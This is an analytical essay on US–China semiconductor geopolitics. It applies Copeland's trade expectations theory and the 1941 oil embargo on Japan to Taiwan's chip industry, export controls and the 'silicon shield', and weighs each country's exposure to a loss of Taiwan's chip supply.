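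Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo. Some think he meant to approve sales case by case, and that officials below him turned the freeze into a total ban. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and part of a policy dating back to the years after the First World War. The answer matters little for Copeland's theory, because Japan lost its oil either way.

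A stronger objection is that Japan brought the embargo on itself. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while the United States was still selling it oil. The embargo therefore explains the timing of Japan's attack on the United States better than it explains Japan's wish for an empire. Modern Diplomacy's *International Conflicts from the View of Trade Expectations Theory* (2020) also links Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to fears about raw materials and trade. Russia had not imposed an embargo like that of 1941, so the case fits the theory only if the fear of being shut out later was enough to cause war.

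### Why chips are not like oil

If China invaded Taiwan, it might capture TSMC's factories and then be unable to run them, because they need foreign machines, spare parts and very pure chemicals. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that an invasion would be attractive if TSMC could produce advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone. A chip factory would be much harder to restart than the oilfields Japan captured in the Second World War. Dutch engineers had sabotaged many of the wells, but the Japanese repaired enough of them to produce large amounts of oil until American submarines sank the tankers.

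According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a war, and China probably couldn't win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, who hold much of the company's knowledge.

Japan was also under more time pressure than China is. An army burns its oil, but chips work for years, so a country cut off from new ones keeps the computing power it has. China can also make its own chips, though not nearly enough of the best ones. Japanese negotiators spent months trying to buy more oil, while Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 when Washington offered to sell it. Beijing would probably have taken the chips if it thought foreign chips were a matter of survival.

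However, chips could give China a motive for war that oil did not give Japan. China could gain from a war even without capturing Taiwan's factories, because destroying them would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Chris McGuire points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Chinese AI chips, unlike most American ones, no longer come from Taiwan. According to the LessWrong post, a war would also probably disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwan's.

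Even so, China would not catch up quickly. If the war stopped all new American supply and Huawei kept producing 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would need about 30 years to get from fewer than 3 million to the current American stock of more than 30 million. At the most optimistic forecast of Huawei's 2030 output, it would need about two years, but the American stock will be much larger by then. Destroying Taiwan's factories would slow the United States without putting China ahead, and it would cut off chips that the rest of China's economy needs.

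### Both countries' reliance on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production depend on which chips count as advanced. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it (Insurance Journal, 2026). ITIF (2025), an American think tank, estimates that Taiwan has 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips but only 18% of chip production overall. The two probably count different generations of chip as advanced, and ITIF's figure may also predate some newer factories outside Taiwan.

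American AI companies depend on TSMC's factories and on other companies in Taiwan. OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems rely on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which Sherry Hsiao wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. Hsiao argues that the AI race has therefore raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before Taiwan made advanced chips.

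China needs Taiwanese chips mainly for the rest of its economy. Its factories put them into phones, cars and machines, many of them for export. AI and other technology goods made up 33% of Chinese exports by August 2026, up from an average of 25% over the preceding decade, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). These exports contain many foreign parts, and technology products made up 37% of China's imports during this boom.

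Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that most Taiwanese chips that reach the United States arrive inside goods assembled in China and other Asian countries. A shortage would therefore affect Chinese assemblers first and American shops soon afterwards.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips and to model a shock to Taiwan's production and a decoupling of economies.

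Input-output tables show indirect purchases that ordinary trade statistics miss. Suppose chips bought directly make up 2% of a car's value. The carmaker also buys electronic modules worth 10% of the car, and chips make up a fifth of the modules' value. Chips then account for 4% of the car, twice the share the carmaker buys directly. Economists add up all the stages with I + A + A² + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹, where A is a table of what each industry buys per dollar of output. The OECD working paper *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* uses such tables to trace chips across industries and borders.

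The result is plausible, since China does so much of the world's electronics assembly. But tables of this kind describe past purchases and usually group many different chips together. A cheap washing-machine chip and a data-centre chip may fall into the same industry, though factories may find substitutes only for the first. The ratio of 2.7 also does not measure how much damage either country would suffer. Pham and Scholten make the related point that $1 billion of irreplaceable lenses for chip-printing machines can matter more than $10 billion of ordinary steel.

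Epoch AI's estimate and Hsiao's argument are about different kinds of exposure. China's economy can be more exposed than America's to a chip shortage while its AI industry is less exposed than America's to the loss of Taiwan. Which matters more depends on whether Chinese leaders fear a recession more than they want to slow American AI.

### Does the silicon shield deter an attack?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect the island. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, describes it as the claim that China would hesitate to attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States would help Taiwan because it needs them too.

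A war over Taiwan would probably hurt China enormously. Bloomberg Economics estimates that it would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* predicts that China would lose the most because it is the largest trading country. These estimates are rough. An earlier Bloomberg analysis in The Columbian listed the difficulty of replacing Taiwan's chips as a key uncertainty.

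Sceptics answer that China wants Taiwan for political reasons that no economic loss would outweigh. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the consequences. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, accepts that the political motive is older than the chip industry but argues that chips still matter. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded because it would have lost too much, and the loss of Taiwan's chips would now add to the damage. If China expected to capture a working chip industry, however, it would have another reason to invade.

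McKinney's argument is more convincing, because an economic cost can deter a government in ordinary years even if it would not deter it after a declaration of independence.

Lawfare suggests that American export controls may be weakening the shield, because a China that can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips would lose less if the factories were destroyed. In the trade model, suppose that China values control of Taiwan so highly that war is worth 4 to it instead of −8. With a 90% chance of continued trade, peace is worth 6 to the very dependent country, which still keeps the peace, but only 2.2 to the less dependent country, which attacks. Reducing a country's dependence therefore removes the fear of a cut-off as a reason for war, but it also leaves the country with less to lose by fighting.

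So far, the controls have probably weakened China's economic reason not to attack Taiwan without removing it. They cover the most advanced AI chips, but Epoch AI's estimate implies that the wider Chinese economy would still suffer badly if it lost Taiwan's chip supply.

It is less certain that dependence on Taiwan's chips would lead the United States to defend the island. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security. Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) warns against letting that interest draw the United States into a war. Dependence could also make Washington more cautious. An exercise described in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found no good short-term response to losing Taiwan's chips, whether China took over peacefully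 or by force. Helping the Taiwanese resist could cause economic turmoil that American voters would not tolerate for long.

Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that any country would send troops only to protect its supply of chips. In an interview reported by NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃*, he said TSMC dislikes the idea of a "silicon shield" because a shield is usually the first thing an enemy hits. He also fears that after an invasion the United States might destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan and rely on those in Arizona.

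Some American writers want to make that a deliberate threat. An article in 19FortyFive argues that a war between the United States and China would cost far more than the loss of the factories, and that most analysts are nonetheless willing to threaten war. This is a fair reply on cost, but if Pham and Scholten are right, foreign suppliers could stop the factories without any bombing. The threat would then add little to deterrence and would give the Taiwanese a reason to distrust their main protector.

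### If each country made its own chips

TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026). President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) gives a lower figure, nearly 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. The country would reach that share only if companies carry out all their plans. The United States has less than 3% of the world's capacity for packaging and testing chips, so American factories alone would not replace Taiwan's.

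As these factories open, China may conclude that Washington has less to lose and is less likely to fight for Taiwan. But Washington would also have less reason to panic in a crisis or to threaten the factories in Taiwan. The net effect on deterrence is hard to predict because Americans have other reasons to defend the island, including its position between Japan and the Philippines.

China is also preparing to do without Taiwan's chip factories. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. She takes this as evidence that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its factories. Taiwan is widening the separation too. Its economy minister told Bloomberg that Taiwan will criminalise unauthorised shipments of AI chips and servers to China, though he gave no date.

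Full self-sufficiency would move China into the right-hand column of the trade model, where being cut off would give it no reason to attack, but the prospect of losing trade would do little to deter it. The years before that may be riskier, because China's technology exports still depend on imported parts while its access to advanced chips is getting worse, a combination that worries Copeland. China could also try to gain Taiwan's chip industry without invading, and *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) examines this possibility. Factories taken over through political pressure would be intact but would still need foreign parts.

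### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Xi Jinping talks about Taiwan as a national question rather than a technological one. In May 2026 he warned that China and the United States could "collide or even clash" if they handled the issue badly, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Did the US-China Summit Make TSMC More Vulnerable?* (2026). In November he said that reunification must happen and that nobody could stop the course of history, though he also spoke of a peaceful route, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). Within hours Taiwan detected about 30 Chinese military aircraft nearby. He was milder about trade, criticising "trade protectionism" at the Shenzhen summit just after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips.

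In 2022 Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist at a government-backed think tank in Beijing, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China should take Taiwan and seize TSMC. This comes close to stating Copeland's theory as a policy. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) notes that her proposal assumes TSMC would survive an invasion, and calls the temptation to seize the company a "silicon magnet". Chen does not set policy, and she was talking about sanctions on the whole economy, which go far beyond controls on AI chips.

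Chinese scholars also know Copeland's work directly. Hu Ran (胡然, 2021), then a doctoral student at Peking University, reviewed it at length in a Chinese strategy journal and explained its link to preventive war. The review shows that the idea is familiar in Beijing's universities, but not that it guides the leadership. Public statements are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, because Xi has little reason to admit that a chip shortage might lead him to attack or hold him back.

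China also has peaceful ways to respond. CSIS imagines a Chinese planner who pools the country's chips, looks for technical ways around American restrictions and hides progress to avoid an early clash. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach advanced AI first, then steal what it can and put the technology to better use. He lists chip factories among the possible targets of a preventive attack, but notes that either country might also attack the other's AI industry in a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons.

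### How new controls could escalate

Since 2022 Beijing has answered chip controls mainly with economic measures, and it has strong ones available. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chip makers need and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chip makers use, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, Warwick Powell, a commentator sympathetic to China's position, cites specialist gases for etching and cleaning chips as another source of leverage. The AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that reserves and second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

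China may also gain leverage over the United States through older chips. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a congressional commission, warns that Chinese factories could drive foreign makers of these chips out of business and leave Americans dependent on China for many electronic devices.

China suspended its latest rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires, and the Shenzhen summit ended without a further extension, according to Miller in *The chip war's next battleground*. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between a deal with Beijing and strict enforcement, and expects something in between.

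China has responded to limits on AI chips with economic retaliation for four years. This is fairly good evidence that such limits do not by themselves lead to war, but weaker evidence about a complete cut-off. Japan also tolerated partial restrictions for about a year, then attacked within five months of losing its oil. The present controls resemble the limits on aviation fuel in 1940 more than the embargo of 1941. Chen's remark suggests that the nearest equivalent to the embargo would be sanctions on China's whole economy.

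The most serious new proposal, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of immersion lithography machines and so limit China's ability to replace foreign chips. The ChinaTalk discussion of the bill suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely than a sudden one to set off another rare-earths crisis.

Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* argues that the AI race and the dispute over Taiwan affect each other. Washington could weaken that connection by naming the goods it will not stop China from importing, such as ordinary chips for phones and cars. Such a promise would protect the trade that gives China the most reason to keep the peace. But Washington has changed its chip rules almost every year since 2022, so Beijing would have little reason to believe the promise would last.
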